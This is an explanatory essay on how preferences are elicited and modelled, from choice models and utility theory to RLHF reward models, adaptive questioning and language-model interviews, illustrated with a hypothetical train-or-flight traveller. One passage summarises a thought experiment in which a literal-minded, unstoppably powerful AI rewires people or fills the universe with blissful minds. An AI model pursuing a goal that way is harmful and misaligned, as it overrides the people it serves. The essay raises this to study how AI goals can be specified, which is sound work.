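# Learning human values from choices: preference elicitation, choice modelling and their limits for AI

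## Preferences, choices and values

Preference elicitation means asking people questions to learn how they rank their options. Choice modelling, a branch of statistics, has much the same aim. An analyst records what people pick in a market or survey and fits a formula that gives the probability of each choice. Transport planners use choice models to forecast how many commuters a new line will carry. AI developers use nearly identical formulas to train chatbots on people's judgements about which of two answers is better. Some writers on AI safety hope these methods can also help give AI systems goals that match human values.

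How much help they can give depends on what "what a person wants" means, and ordinary speech runs several meanings together.

### A traveller who says one thing and books another

A hypothetical traveller makes the same journey several times a year and can take a train or a plane. She says that flying less matters to her, but she usually flies. If she thought it over with all the figures in front of her, she might conclude either that the flights are worth it or that she should take the train.

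An analyst can describe her bookings with a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to the options she prefers. Suppose hers subtracts 0.02 for every euro, 0.5 for every hour and 0.004 for every kilogram of carbon dioxide. These weights are invented, as are the prices, times and emissions in the table.

| | Train | Flight |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 100 euros (−2.0) | 110 euros (−2.2) |
| Time | 7 hours (−3.5) | 4 hours (−2.0) |
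| Carbon dioxide | 25 kg (−0.1) | 150 kg (−0.6) |
| Utility | −5.6 | −4.8 |

The flight's utility is higher by 0.8, but she does not always fly. A choice model accounts for this by adding a random term to each option's utility to represent whatever the analyst cannot see, such as a strike or a friend who lives along the line. In the common logit model, a gap of 0.8 means that she flies about 69% of the time.

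A preference is a person's ranking of one option over another. *Preferences* (2006), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines it as a subjective comparative evaluation, which distinguishes it from a claim that trains are simply better than planes. Economists usually add that the comparison includes everything the person cares about. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, a chapter on the foundations of economics, gives the example of Bonnie, who would like to go out with her friends but stays at home because she promised to babysit. Most people would say that Bonnie preferred going out but kept her promise anyway, whereas an economist would say that she preferred staying at home, because her ranking already took the promise into account.

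That usage removes some of the traveller's apparent inconsistency. On carbon alone, the train scores 0.5 higher. At 0.02 per euro, she would therefore pay up to 25 euros to avoid the flight's extra 125 kilograms. So "flying less matters to me" can be a true report about one consideration, even though the three hours she saves by flying outweigh it.

But suppose a survey offers her the same two tickets and she picks the train. Her stated preference, which an analyst infers from answers to surveys or hypothetical choices, then conflicts with her revealed preference, which the analyst infers from choices with real consequences. Her bookings don't settle the conflict, even though she paid for them, because they also depend on what she believed at the time. If she wrongly thought that engineering works had closed the railway, her plane ticket is no evidence that she ranks the flight above the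 train.

Her preference on reflection is the ranking she would endorse after thinking carefully with the relevant facts in hand. In the example, with the other weights fixed, the train ranks above the flight once the weight she gives to carbon passes 0.0104 per kilogram, about 2.6 times its present value. Reflection might or might not raise the weight that far. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two situations. She may already have a settled ranking that she has yet to discover, in which case careful thought can lead only to that ranking. Or her preferences may be incomplete in a way she could resolve in several directions, and then nothing about her today determines which ranking she will reach. The difference matters for predicting her reflective preference, but her past bookings would look the same in both cases.

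Welfare is how well a person's life goes for them. Philosophers disagree about what it consists in. Some point to material conditions such as food, shelter and health care, others to satisfied wishes, and others to states of mind such as happiness. On most of these views, satisfying a genuine preference can fail to improve a person's welfare. If the traveller takes the slow train for the sake of strangers who will live with a warmer climate, she gets what she prefers but may have a worse day.

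A value is a standard that a person uses to judge options and to criticise her own preferences. Honesty and fairness are values, and avoiding harm to the climate may be one of the traveller's. If so, her remark about flying less expresses a standard for judging her preferences, as well as one factor she weighs when choosing. She can prefer the flight, take it, and still think she ought to have preferred the train.

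These distinctions matter in practice when an AI system books the trip. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, separates six things that such a system might follow: a person's instructions, her intentions, her revealed preferences, the preferences she would have if she were rational and informed, her interests, and values, meaning what the system morally ought to do according to an individual or a society. An assistant that follows the traveller's revealed preferences books the flight. One that follows her informed preferences has to predict what she would choose after her evening of reflection. One that follows her interests might choose whichever journey leaves her less exhausted, whatever she says she wants. Gabriel argues that data on human behaviour cannot by themselves settle which of these to aim for, because people can be mistaken in what they do and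 in what they believe they ought to do.

### What a representation theorem shows

A representation theorem proves that if a person's rankings meet certain consistency conditions, then some set of numbers, called a utility function, reproduces them. The mathematics doesn't require people to have quantities of satisfaction in their heads, although talk of utility functions can suggest that they do.

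For choices without risk, two conditions do most of the work. Completeness requires that, for any two options, she prefers one of them or is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that if she ranks the train at least as high as the coach, and the coach at least as high as the car, then she ranks the train at least as high as the car. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* offers a homely way to see why these suffice when the options are finite in number. Write the options on lined paper, better ones on higher lines and equally good ones on the same line. Completeness guarantees every option a place, and transitivity guarantees that no option needs two places. Then number the lines in any way that rises towards the top. (With infinitely many options the proof needs a further condition, continuity, which rules out certain jumps in the ranking.)

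The result is an ordinal utility function, in which only the order of the numbers matters. If we only need to represent how the traveller ranks two tickets, we could replace −4.8 and −5.6 with 2 and 1, or with a million and 7.

We need more information to give the distances between the numbers a meaning, and the classic source is choices involving risk. Frank Ramsey sketched the method in the 1920s, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern refined it in 1944. Suppose the traveller likes the flight best, the train second and cancelling the trip least. We can set the utility of the flight at 1 and that of cancelling at 0, then offer her a choice between the train for certain and a gamble that gives her the flight with probability *p* and no trip otherwise. We vary *p* until she no longer cares which she gets. If that happens at *p* = 0.9, the train has utility 0.9. On this scale, the step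 from cancelling to the train is nine times as large as the step from the train to the flight.

The proof that such a scale exists needs an extra condition, called independence. If two gambles differ in a single prize, she must prefer the gamble with the prize she prefers. She must also treat a gamble over gambles as equivalent to a simple gamble with the same overall probability of each prize, so she can't value the suspense of the extra stage. Given these conditions, the utility of any gamble is the average of its prizes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. These utilities form a cardinal utility function, and only its zero and its unit are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit.

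Both theorems are conditional, and neither is evidence that anyone meets the conditions. A standard counterexample is a row of a thousand cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. A drinker cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so she is indifferent between them, yet she may clearly prefer the first cup to the last. Her indifference is not transitive, so no utility function of the simple kind fits her preferences. Experimenters have found systematic violations of the conditions in human subjects, and *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* reports that few economists consider the conditions universal truths. One can still defend them as standards of rationality. A person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will, in principle, pay a small fee for each swap around the circle and end up with what she started with, minus the fees. This argument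 gives people a reason to avoid circular preferences, though critics dispute even that, but it does not show that people do avoid them.

The theorems also do not make utility a measure of welfare. Earlier economists used the word to mean pleasure, and supposed that people choose whatever gives them the most of it. Vilfredo Pareto objected in the early twentieth century that nobody could measure pleasure accurately, and economists came to treat a person's ranking of options as basic and the utility number as a label for an option's place in that ranking. When a modern economist writes that the traveller maximises utility by flying, the claim is only that she ranks no available option higher, which would be just as true if she flew out of habit and hated it.

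### Two traditions, one formula

Choice models began in the psychology laboratory. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed a model of why people who compare two stimuli, such as two weights, do not always give the same answer. In Thurstone's model, each stimulus produces an impression that varies from one occasion to the next, and the person picks the stimulus that makes the stronger impression. How often the person picks one over the other therefore gives information about how different the two seem on average.

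Economists were moving the other way, towards a theory without psychology. In 1938, Paul Samuelson proposed to build the theory of the consumer on choices alone. His central condition, the weak axiom of revealed preference, requires that if someone chooses *x* when *y* is available, she never chooses *y* without also choosing *x* when both are available. Choices that satisfy a strong enough version of this condition behave as if they came from a complete and transitive ranking, and Samuelson hoped that economists could then stop referring to what goes on in people's minds. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* argues that the programme fails because choices are evidence of preferences only when combined with assumptions about beliefs. Romeo, for example, poisons himself because he believes Juliet is dead. He could in fact have eloped with her, but nobody would infer that he preferred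 death. The argument seems right, and it applies equally to an AI system that infers what people want from their behaviour.

Daniel McFadden's work joined the two lines. In *Economic Choices*, McFadden (2000) recalls that before the 1960s, economists who applied their theory to data mostly used market-wide figures and treated each market as one representative consumer. McFadden wanted to explain choices among a few distinct alternatives, such as car, bus or train. Writing in ACCESS Magazine, he credits Thurstone, the economist Jacob Marschak and the psychologist Duncan Luce with the ideas that he made practical. Luce had assumed in 1959 that the odds between two options stay the same whatever else is on offer, a property now known as the independence of irrelevant alternatives. McFadden's method, conditional logit analysis, dates from the 1970s, and according to the Nobel Prize's page *Daniel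 L. McFadden*, it helped to predict how many people would use public transport.

AI researchers came to preferences from a different problem, how to describe what someone wants to a program that recommends or acts for her. A full ranking of her options is often too long to write down, since ten yes-or-no features already make 1,024 options. Part of this work therefore concerns compact languages for preferences, with statements such as "if the trip takes under five hours, train rather than plane". Another part concerns elicitation, which means choosing questions that will identify a good decision before the user loses patience. *Preferences in AI* (Domshlak et al., 2011) surveyed the field under representation, reasoning and learning. Hüllermeier and Słowiński call the last of these preference learning, broadly machine learning on data that consist of preferences.

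Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) combines the two traditions. A person compares two outputs of an AI system, such as two chatbot answers or two short clips of a robot's behaviour, and marks the better one. Developers use many such judgements to fit a reward model, a learned function that scores outputs, and then train the system to produce outputs that score highly. *RENEW* (2026) describes the standard version, in which each comparison is labelled 0, 1 or, for a tie, 0.5, and the probability that a person picks one clip over another depends only on the difference between their rewards. The formula for this probability is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which is the logit model with two options. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that fitting a reward model this way is maximum-likelihood estimation of a choice model, the same procedure that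 a transport economist uses to model how commuters choose between buses and trains.

The same formula is used to model commuters' choices and raters' judgements, but the judgements are more like stated preferences than revealed ones. A rater is seldom affected by which answer she marks as better, whereas a commuter has to ride the bus she chose.

It is also difficult to measure how much better one option is than another. Von Neumann and Morgenstern inferred differences in utility from choices between gambles, whereas the Bradley–Terry model infers them from how often people disagree or waver. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) argues that this frequency can be a poor guide to importance. Suppose two answers differ only by an obvious spelling mistake, while in a second pair one answer gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerous advice. If nearly everyone picks the better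 answer in both pairs, the model assigns both improvements the same value. If raters notice the dangerous advice less reliably than the typo, the result is worse, because the model values the medical correction below the spelling correction. In the paper's experiments, the model also poorly predicted raters' direct judgements of how much better one answer was than another.

### From choice data to machine ethics

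*Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012), a chapter by two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggests that these tools might help with the values of a very powerful AI system. The chapter starts from the possibility that a self-improving AI system could become too powerful for people to stop, so its designers would have to get its goals right beforehand. It then tries out moral theories on an imaginary genie of enormous power that takes every instruction literally. The genie fills the universe with tiny minds that repeat one blissful experience for ever when it is told to maximise pleasure. If it is told to satisfy human desires, it may find it easier to rewire people to want only to lie quietly on the ground.

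They argue that asking people to write down their values more carefully would not solve the problem, because people know their own desires poorly. They cite an experiment in which men chose the more attractive of two photographed faces and then explained their choice. Sometimes the researchers secretly swapped the photographs before the men explained their choice. Very few of the men noticed, and the rest gave reasons for preferring the face they had rejected.

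Muehlhauser and Helm therefore propose to extrapolate a person's values by working out what they would be if she knew more, had more of the desires she wants to have, and had acquired them through processes she approves of. Their Mary wants cake and wishes that she did not, and extrapolation might remove that desire. Philosophers call such views ideal-preference or full-information theories of value, and Richard Brandt and Peter Railton developed well-known versions. The best-known application to AI is Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (2004), in which an AI system would act on what humanity would wish "if we knew more, thought faster" and had grown up further together, wherever those wishes converge. This is attractive because the system would not make today's mistakes a permanent part of its goals, but nobody can observe an idealised preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia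 of Philosophy finds no easy way to determine one from a person's actual preferences and circumstances, and Gabriel adds that a fully informed and consistent person may still want to harm herself or others.

In this programme, choice modelling would supply the preferences to be extrapolated. In a list of next steps, Muehlhauser and Helm recommend that economists, neuroscientists and AI researchers extend existing results in choice modelling and preference acquisition "to extract preferences from human behavior and brain activity", citing the survey by Domshlak et al. for preference acquisition. The recommendation is one sentence long and does not explain how to do this, though they go on to speculate that each brain may contain a more consistent utility function than behaviour expresses. They also acknowledge that other questions remain open, including which procedure should do the extrapolating,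 whose values it should use, and whether different people's values would converge.

For the traveller, the first step is to estimate the three weights from her bookings and some assumptions about what she believed when she made them. This gives 0.02, 0.5 and 0.004. The second step, extrapolation, is to determine what she would think of those weights after reflection, and in particular whether the third would rise above 0.0104. In ordinary RLHF, developers carry out only the first step.

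## Choosing what to observe and what to ask

To estimate the traveller's three weights, an analyst needs data that each weight affects. Her bookings, her clicks and a page in her own words would each leave something out, and more data of the same kind would fill only some of the gaps. The designer of the study or AI system therefore has to decide early what to record and which questions are worth the traveller's time.

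### What each kind of data shows and hides

| Data | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Market choices | Trade-offs she makes with her own money | Her beliefs, options she never noticed, and the separate effects of attributes that always come together |
| Clicks and viewing time | What holds her attention, in huge quantities | Whether she was glad afterwards |
| Discrete choice experiments | Trade-offs between options that may not exist yet | Whether she would choose the same way with real money |
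| Pairwise comparisons of AI outputs | Which of two outputs a rater judges better | The reason, the size of the difference, and any output outside the pair |
| Ratings | Rough strength of approval for a single item | What "4 out of 5" means to this particular rater |
| Demonstrations | A whole course of action that she finds acceptable | Which parts of it mattered, and what she would do with more skill |
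| Free text | Reasons, conditions and concerns that no designer listed | Exact trade-offs, and whatever she cannot put into words |

Clicks are the easiest of these to collect. Recommender systems, the programs that pick posts, films or products for each user, learn mostly from clicks and other signs of engagement, such as likes and replies. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) use the example of a party to show how such data can mislead. A guest finishes a bowl of chips, so the host concludes that he wants more and refills it. The guest finishes that bowl too, but later wishes he had eaten less. More observations of this kind would only have made the host more confident in the wrong conclusion.

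One remedy is to let people say what they want from the system. *CTRL-Rec* (2025) describes recommendations that change as soon as a user types a request such as "I want content that helps me learn about other perspectives", a wish that may not show up in the user's engagement history. Platforms already make some use of surveys and user controls, but *CTRL-Rec* notes that these signals are sparse. Designers often have to choose between plentiful data on what people pay attention to and limited data on what they would endorse.

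Ratings and comparisons are more deliberate than clicks, but they leave out most of what the rater noticed. Stanford AI Lab's *RL Throws Away Almost Everything Evaluators Have to Say* gives the example of a baker who learns only that a cake scored four out of five. The baker has to keep trying variations, when a critic's comments could have identified the fault and suggested a fix. A comparison between two cakes would carry even less information, at most one bit if ties are not allowed. With comparisons, though, raters don't have to decide what a four means, which is an advantage when hundreds of them contribute to the same reward model.

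Demonstrations carry more information per example but are harder to interpret. Suppose an assistant has a recording of the traveller filtering out departures before nine while booking a trip. She may hate early mornings, or she may have a child to take to school, in which case she might accept an earlier departure during the school holidays. The recording also doesn't show better journeys that she failed to find.

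### Designing a choice experiment

However many bookings we collect, market data cannot separate the weights a traveller gives to two attributes that always change in fixed proportion. Suppose that on every route the traveller uses, each hour she saves by flying adds exactly 40 kilograms of carbon dioxide. With the weights from the opening example, the saved hour adds 0.5 to the flight's utility and the carbon subtracts 0.16, for a net gain of 0.34. Apart from price, her bookings depend only on that net figure. Someone who cared nothing for the climate and gave an hour a weight of 0.34 would book in the same pattern, as would someone with weights of 0.74 per hour and 0.01 per kilogram.

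They would differ over a new fast train that saved three hours with no extra carbon. The improvement is worth 1.02 to the person who ignores the climate, 1.5 to the traveller and 2.22 to the third person. An analyst who picked one set of weights because it fitted the bookings could therefore forecast demand for the new train badly, and could not detect the problem from the old data.

The same difficulty affects the data that AI developers use. If the more accurate of two chatbot answers is always the longer one, developers cannot tell from the choices whether raters reward accuracy or length. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, point out that options usually differ in many ways at once, which leaves the reasons for a choice unclear. They propose expressing a fitted model's inferences in ordinary language so that people can edit them.

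A discrete choice experiment prevents the problem. It is a survey of hypothetical choices in which the designer chooses how to combine attributes, rather than relying on the combinations found in the market.

The designer first lists the attributes, which should include everything that matters to the respondents and could differ between the options. If the survey leaves out luggage, the traveller may guess that a cheap ticket doesn't include any, and the estimated weight on price will also reflect that guess. Early interviews help to find such omissions.

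Each attribute then needs levels, the values that will appear in the questions. They should cover what is on sale now and anything the analyst wants to forecast. The train might cost 60, 90 or 120 euros, take five, six or seven hours, and produce 10, 25 or 40 kilograms of emissions. The flight gets three levels of its own for each attribute. If the levels are too close together, nobody reacts to the differences, and if they are too far apart, everyone picks the same option.

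The designer next combines the levels into choice sets, the groups of options that appear together in one question. Here is one for the traveller:

| | Train | Flight |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 90 euros | 150 euros |
| Door-to-door time | 7 hours | 4 hours |
| Carbon dioxide | 25 kg | 150 kg |

Which would you book: the train, the flight, or neither?

If she picks the flight and makes no error in choosing, then three hours are worth more to her than 60 euros plus whatever she would pay to avoid 125 kilograms of carbon dioxide. Her choice gives one inequality with two unknowns. Another question might keep the prices and times the same but raise the flight's emissions to 200 kilograms. If she then switches to the train, the switch is evidence only about how much she values avoiding emissions.

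Three attributes with three levels each give 27 possible trains and 27 possible flights, or 729 pairs. Nobody will answer that many questions, so the designer picks a subset. A standard method is to use an orthogonal design, in which each level of one attribute appears equally often with each level of every other attribute. Eighteen questions are enough for this example.

A design this small typically assumes that each attribute contributes to utility separately. If an extra hour bothers the traveller more on an expensive ticket than on a cheap one, that interaction will distort the estimates for time and price, and the 18 answers may not be enough to detect it. Before the survey goes out, a designer who suspects an interaction has to include questions that can measure it.

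The "neither" option lets respondents opt out. Without it, people who would rather stay at home have to choose a ticket, and the survey will overstate demand. But some respondents also use it to avoid a hard comparison, and then the analyst doesn't learn which ticket they prefer. One solution is to ask afterwards which ticket they would take if they had to travel.

Designers often add a question with a dominated option, one that is worse in some respect and better in none. For example, a survey might offer two trains that differ only in price, with one costing 50 euros more. A respondent who picks the more expensive train may not be reading the questions. But she may also suspect that it has better seats, so one such choice is weak grounds for discarding her answers. One or two of these questions are enough, because almost everyone answers them the same way and researchers learn little from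 them about how people trade time against money.

### Asking the question that is worth most

In a fixed questionnaire, everyone answers the same 18 questions. An adaptive one uses each answer to choose the next question and can stop as soon as further answers would not improve the decision.

Suppose an assistant has to book the traveller's next trip, and only price and time matter. The flight costs 60 euros more than the train and saves three hours. The assistant's designers estimate from other customers that an hour is equally likely to be worth 10 or 40 euros to her. If it is worth 10, she loses 30 euros by flying, because she pays 60 to save time worth 30. If it is worth 40, she gains 60. The expected gain from flying is 15 euros, so an assistant that has to decide now should book the flight.

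An assistant that knew the value of her time would book the flight only if her time was worth 40, and the expected gain would be half of 60, or 30 euros. A perfectly reliable answer is therefore worth 30 minus 15, or 15 euros. This difference is the expected value of information, which is the expected result of deciding after the answer minus that of deciding now.

Real answers are sometimes wrong. Suppose her answer is right 80% of the time. If she indicates 40, then 40 is correct with probability 0.8, and flying has an expected gain of 0.8 × 60 − 0.2 × 30 = 42 euros. If she indicates 10, flying has an expected loss of 12 euros, so the assistant books the train and gains nothing. The two answers are equally likely, so the average gain is 21 euros, and the question is worth 6 euros. If her answers were right less than two-thirds of the time, the question would be worth nothing, because the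 assistant should book the flight whatever she said.

Whether the assistant should ask again depends on her first answer. After an answer of 40, a second question is worthless, because even a contradictory reply would only return the odds to even, and flying is still the better choice at even odds. After an answer of 10, a second question is worth 4.80 euros. If she would pay 2 euros to avoid the time and annoyance of answering again, the assistant should stop in the first case and ask again in the second. This assumes that errors in her two answers are independent. If she misunderstood the question, she may make the same mistake when it is repeated.

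*Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) applied this reasoning to prenatal testing. The available tests could detect a chromosomal abnormality but raised the risk of miscarriage, and the decision had more than 70 possible outcomes. Clinicians often used one set of utilities for all patients and so recommended testing for all women over 35. In the paper's model, however, the best choice depended heavily on how a woman felt about miscarriage and about having a child with Down's syndrome.

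Their method starts with a probability distribution over utility functions, which can come from databases of earlier patients. The program finds the strategy that is best on average, asks the question with the highest value of information, updates the distribution and repeats. The questions are about gambles like those of von Neumann and Morgenstern. The program stops when the expected loss from using its current strategy, instead of the one that would be best for this particular patient, falls below a threshold. In the traveller's case, that loss starts at 15 euros, the same as the value of a perfect answer.

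Chajewska and colleagues also prove a result that makes the search for questions much easier. When the patient's utilities for different outcomes are independent of each other, the best question about an outcome is always at a point where the best strategy changes. For the traveller, that point is 20 euros an hour, where three hours are worth exactly 60 euros. So the assistant should ask whether an hour is worth more than 20 euros to her, and doesn't need to find the exact figure. People make most of their mistakes on questions close to their own point of indifference. But if her true figure is about 20, a mistake does little harm, because the two journeys are almost equally good for her.

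Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, adds an explicit penalty for each question and plans several questions ahead. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a model for choosing a sequence of actions when part of the situation is hidden. Here the hidden part is the user's utility function, and the actions are asking another question or making the final decision.

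Looking more than one question ahead matters because a question may be useful only in combination with another. Suppose the flight is worth 50 euros more to the traveller than the train before the assistant considers that she can work on board the train and that it arrives in the city centre. Each of these features is worth either nothing or 30 euros to her, independently and with equal probability, so on average the flight is still ahead by 20 euros. If the assistant asks about only one feature and she says it is worth 30 euros, the flight is still ahead by 5. An assistant that looks only one question ahead therefore gives each question a value of zero and books the flight. But with probability one quarter both features are worth 30 euros, and then the train is better by 10 euros. Asking both questions is therefore worth 2.50 euros on average.

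Planning ahead takes a lot of computation. In *Preference Modeling and Preference Elicitation*, Viappiani calls the full calculation impractical except in trivial cases and treats one-step lookahead as the workable substitute. Boutilier's formulation also assumes that the user's utility function does not change during questioning.

### Regret and precision as alternatives

All of this depends on probabilities that the designers may have no good basis for choosing. Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues developed an approach that doesn't need them in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*. It keeps the set of all utility functions consistent with the answers so far. An option's regret is how far it falls short of the best option, and minimax regret picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

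| | Hour worth 10 euros | Hour worth 40 euros | Expected gain | Worst result | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly | −30 | +60 | 15 | −30 | 30 |
| Take the train | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 |

Minimax regret favours the flight, and so does expected gain. An even more cautious rule, based only on the worst result, favours the train. If there were only a 20% chance that her time is worth 40 euros an hour, flying would have an expected loss of 12 euros, but minimax regret would still favour the flight because it doesn't depend on how likely each case is.

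The same criterion can guide the choice of questions. *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, by Wang and Boutilier, compares procedures for reducing the largest regret with as few questions as possible. Updating is simple because each answer rules out the utility functions that conflict with it. However, Viappiani notes that the approach cannot handle errors. If the traveller wrongly indicates 10 euros, the program rules out 40 for good and books the train with a calculated regret of zero, whereas the probabilistic assistant would still give 40 a one-in-five chance.

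Statisticians have another aim: to estimate the weights precisely, whatever decision follows. Their main tool is Fisher information, which measures how much an analyst can expect to learn about an unknown quantity from an observation. The Stanford course slides *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* apply it to the Bradley–Terry model. If *p* is the probability that a person picks the first of two options, the information in her answer is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*). This product is 0.25 when she is equally likely to pick either option and about 0.01 when the analyst is 99% sure of her answer. With the weights invented for the traveller, she would pick the train over the flight in the sample question about 55% of the time, so the question is close to ideal by this measure.

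When several weights are unknown, the analyst must decide which kind of precision matters. A-optimal designs minimise the average variance of the estimates, E-optimal designs minimise the variance of the worst-measured combination of weights, and D-optimal designs shrink the overall region of uncertainty. Under D-optimality, the gain from a question is log(1 + *p*(1 − *p*)*v*), where *v* is the variance of the analyst's current estimate of the utility gap between the two options. This gain is large when the analyst expects a close choice but is very unsure of the gap.

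The formula also explains why it is hard to learn separate weights for attributes that always move together. In the traveller's bookings, one combination of the weights on time and carbon had no effect on any choice, so the bookings contain no information about it. Only a question that separates time from carbon can provide any.

These designs can tire people. The formula favours pairs that differ in many attributes, and a respondent who faces such pairs for half an hour may start to pick the cheaper option every time. Her answers then reflect a shortcut she adopted for the survey. An expected 50–50 split can also mislead, because the analyst may predict it either when he knows little about the traveller or when he knows that she is torn. The question is worth asking only in the first case. Designs based on information gain account for this by subtracting the uncertainty that would remain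 even if the analyst knew her utilities exactly.

Fisher designs and the value of information can recommend different questions. Suppose the assistant doesn't know how much the traveller values a window seat, and both journeys offer one. A D-optimal design may include several questions about window seats, but the answers have zero value for this booking because they can't affect which journey she should choose. Aiming for general precision wastes her time if she is making a single booking, but it is sensible when the estimates will inform many later decisions that nobody can list in advance, as in a transport forecast or a reward model.

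The Stanford slides apply the same mathematics to language models and suggest that careful selection can save 80% of the cost of human comparisons. According to the slides, the gains should be largest with fewer than about 10,000 comparisons and a diverse set of prompts. They also describe a driving simulator in which a car drove erratically before any comparisons, kept to its lane after 30 and avoided collisions after 70. Savings this large depend on having a roughly correct model of how people choose.

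### Letting people answer in words

All the questions so far have a fixed form, so the designer must already know which attributes matter. If the traveller avoids flying because turbulence frightens her, a designer who asks only about price, time and carbon will misread her choices. She could explain this in one sentence, but until recently software could do little with such an explanation.

In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023), Li and colleagues tested language models as interviewers, a method they called Generative Active Task Elicitation (GATE). GPT-4, then a leading model, questioned people about their tastes in online articles, when stealing food is morally acceptable, and which email addresses a form should accept. It asked open questions, yes-or-no questions or questions about borderline cases it had made up. The comparison groups wrote their own instructions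 or labelled examples. The researchers then checked how well a model could predict each person's judgements on new cases. The interviews were often more informative than written instructions or labelled examples, and participants reported that the interviews took less effort and raised considerations they had not thought of.

The last result may be good or bad. A question about turbulence might remind the traveller of something she has always disliked, or it might make her nervous about flying for the first time. Higher accuracy straight after the interview doesn't show which happened.

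*Large Language Models are Competitive Near Cold-start Recommenders* (2023) compared recommendations based on users' own descriptions of their tastes with collaborative filtering, which predicts what a person will like from the ratings of people with similar histories. The descriptions alone gave competitive results near a cold start, when the system had few ratings to use.

Cruz, Kleinberg and Abebe (2026), in *Text as the Richest Preference Signal*, compared three ways of representing users, including users with longer histories. The first was a table of the items each user had interacted with, the second was a free-form text profile of the user's preferences, and the third was a short list of features that a language model extracted from the profile. Predictions from text were substantially better than collaborative filtering when histories were short, and remained competitive as histories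 grew. The short list kept most of the text's predictive power, and a person can read it to inspect what the system has inferred. Simple combinations of all three representations predicted best.

Combinations did best, which suggests that the text and the history each contain information the other lacks. The traveller can write that she likes quiet carriages without knowing that she never pays more than 10 euros for one, and her bookings might show the limit but not the reason. The study doesn't show whether text is better evidence of what people would endorse on reflection, because a profile can predict a person's habits very well without capturing her regrets about them.

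In more recent systems, a language model conducts the interview and a statistical method does the calculations. Eichelbeck, Voigt and Althoff (2026), in *Supporting High-Stakes Decision Making Through Interactive Preference Elicitation in the Latent Space*, used this approach for people looking for a home to rent, who make that choice too rarely to have a useful history. An automated interview supplies the starting probabilities, and the person then compares pairs of homes while the program updates its estimates in real time. They tested the method on rental listings from two large European cities. This split is attractive because later comparisons can correct a bad guess from the interview.

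*Social Media Feed Elicitation* (Popowski, 2026) used interviews to help people describe the feed they want. The experiment assigned 400 participants to an interview, writing their own description, or a version of the system without the interview. Popowski concludes that interviews increase people's control over their feeds. But participants judged a fixed collection of posts straight away, so the experiment cannot show whether they would still want the same feed a month later.

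*AI Agents Can Enable Superior Market Designs* (Rusak, Manning and Horton, 2025) reports an experiment in which people described their tastes in roles they might be assigned, and a language model converted the descriptions into cardinal utilities, which measure how strongly each person prefers one role to another. The researchers used these utilities in several procedures for allocating the roles. One of them, the Hylland–Zeckhauser mechanism, requires cardinal utilities, which people find tedious to report. If the conversion works, it removes a practical obstacle to better allocation.

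A sentence such as "I'd much rather work with people than with spreadsheets" doesn't determine a numerical utility, so the model has to supply one, presumably from patterns in how other people write and choose. It may therefore assign a more typical writer's utilities to someone who has unusual tastes or habitually understates things. Asking a sample of participants to choose between gambles or make priced trade-offs would show how often that happens.

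### When adaptive questions do worse than random ones

Adaptive questioning uses early answers to choose later questions, so misleading early answers lead to poorly chosen later questions. In machine learning, letting an algorithm choose which examples to ask about is called active learning. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) studied this risk for moral judgements, such as which of two patients should receive a kidney, in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*.

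Moral preferences can be hard to learn from people's choices because those choices are not always consistent. In a study by Boestler and colleagues (2024), participants judged 60 pairs of kidney patients a day for ten days. Many participants considerably changed the weight they gave to features such as years of life gained between sessions. Six pairs appeared repeatedly, and on some of these, participants departed from their own usual answer between 10% and 18% of the time. Answers varied more on pairs that people found difficult.

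Keswani and colleagues simulated people with known utilities to measure how well different methods of choosing questions recovered those utilities. In the basic set-up, each simulated person gave random weights to three to 15 features and answered five to 50 comparisons. One adaptive method chose pairs close to the current boundary between predicted answers. The other, a Bayesian method, chose pairs by information gain, and the baseline chose them at random. The researchers scored all three methods on 1,000 new comparisons and averaged the results over 50 simulated people.

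When preferences stayed fixed and the model was right, both adaptive methods beat random questions. The researchers then made the simulated people change their minds partway through. Some dropped every feature except the most important one, some began with one feature and later used them all, and some switched to entirely new weights. With five features, the Bayesian method recovered well, overtaking random questions within about 20 further comparisons after a complete switch. With ten features and a drastic or late change, both adaptive methods did no better than random questions, and sometimes worse, for the rest of the session, because they were still using answers that no longer applied.

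The adaptive methods also lost much of their advantage over random questions when the program had the wrong model of how people decide. Some simulated people followed if-then rules, such as giving priority to any patient over 50 regardless of exact age, while the program assumed they used a weighted sum of the features. With many features, the Bayesian method had only a marginal lead after 30 comparisons. With few features, both adaptive methods were about as good as random questions or worse. When the importance of one feature depended on another, the adaptive methods kept their lead only if there were few such interactions.

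The Bayesian method still needed fewer questions than random selection when the noise came only from people being inconsistent on close calls. But when their underlying weights varied from one answer to the next, it helped only if the variation was small.

These simulations show what can go wrong, not how often it does. The kidney data show that many people's weights drift, but not as sharply as in the harshest simulations. Drift is probably less of a risk with the traveller than with a kidney panel, since she has made the trip many times and has few attributes to weigh. Someone who faces an unfamiliar moral dilemma may be forming a view while answering, so their first ten answers deserve less trust.

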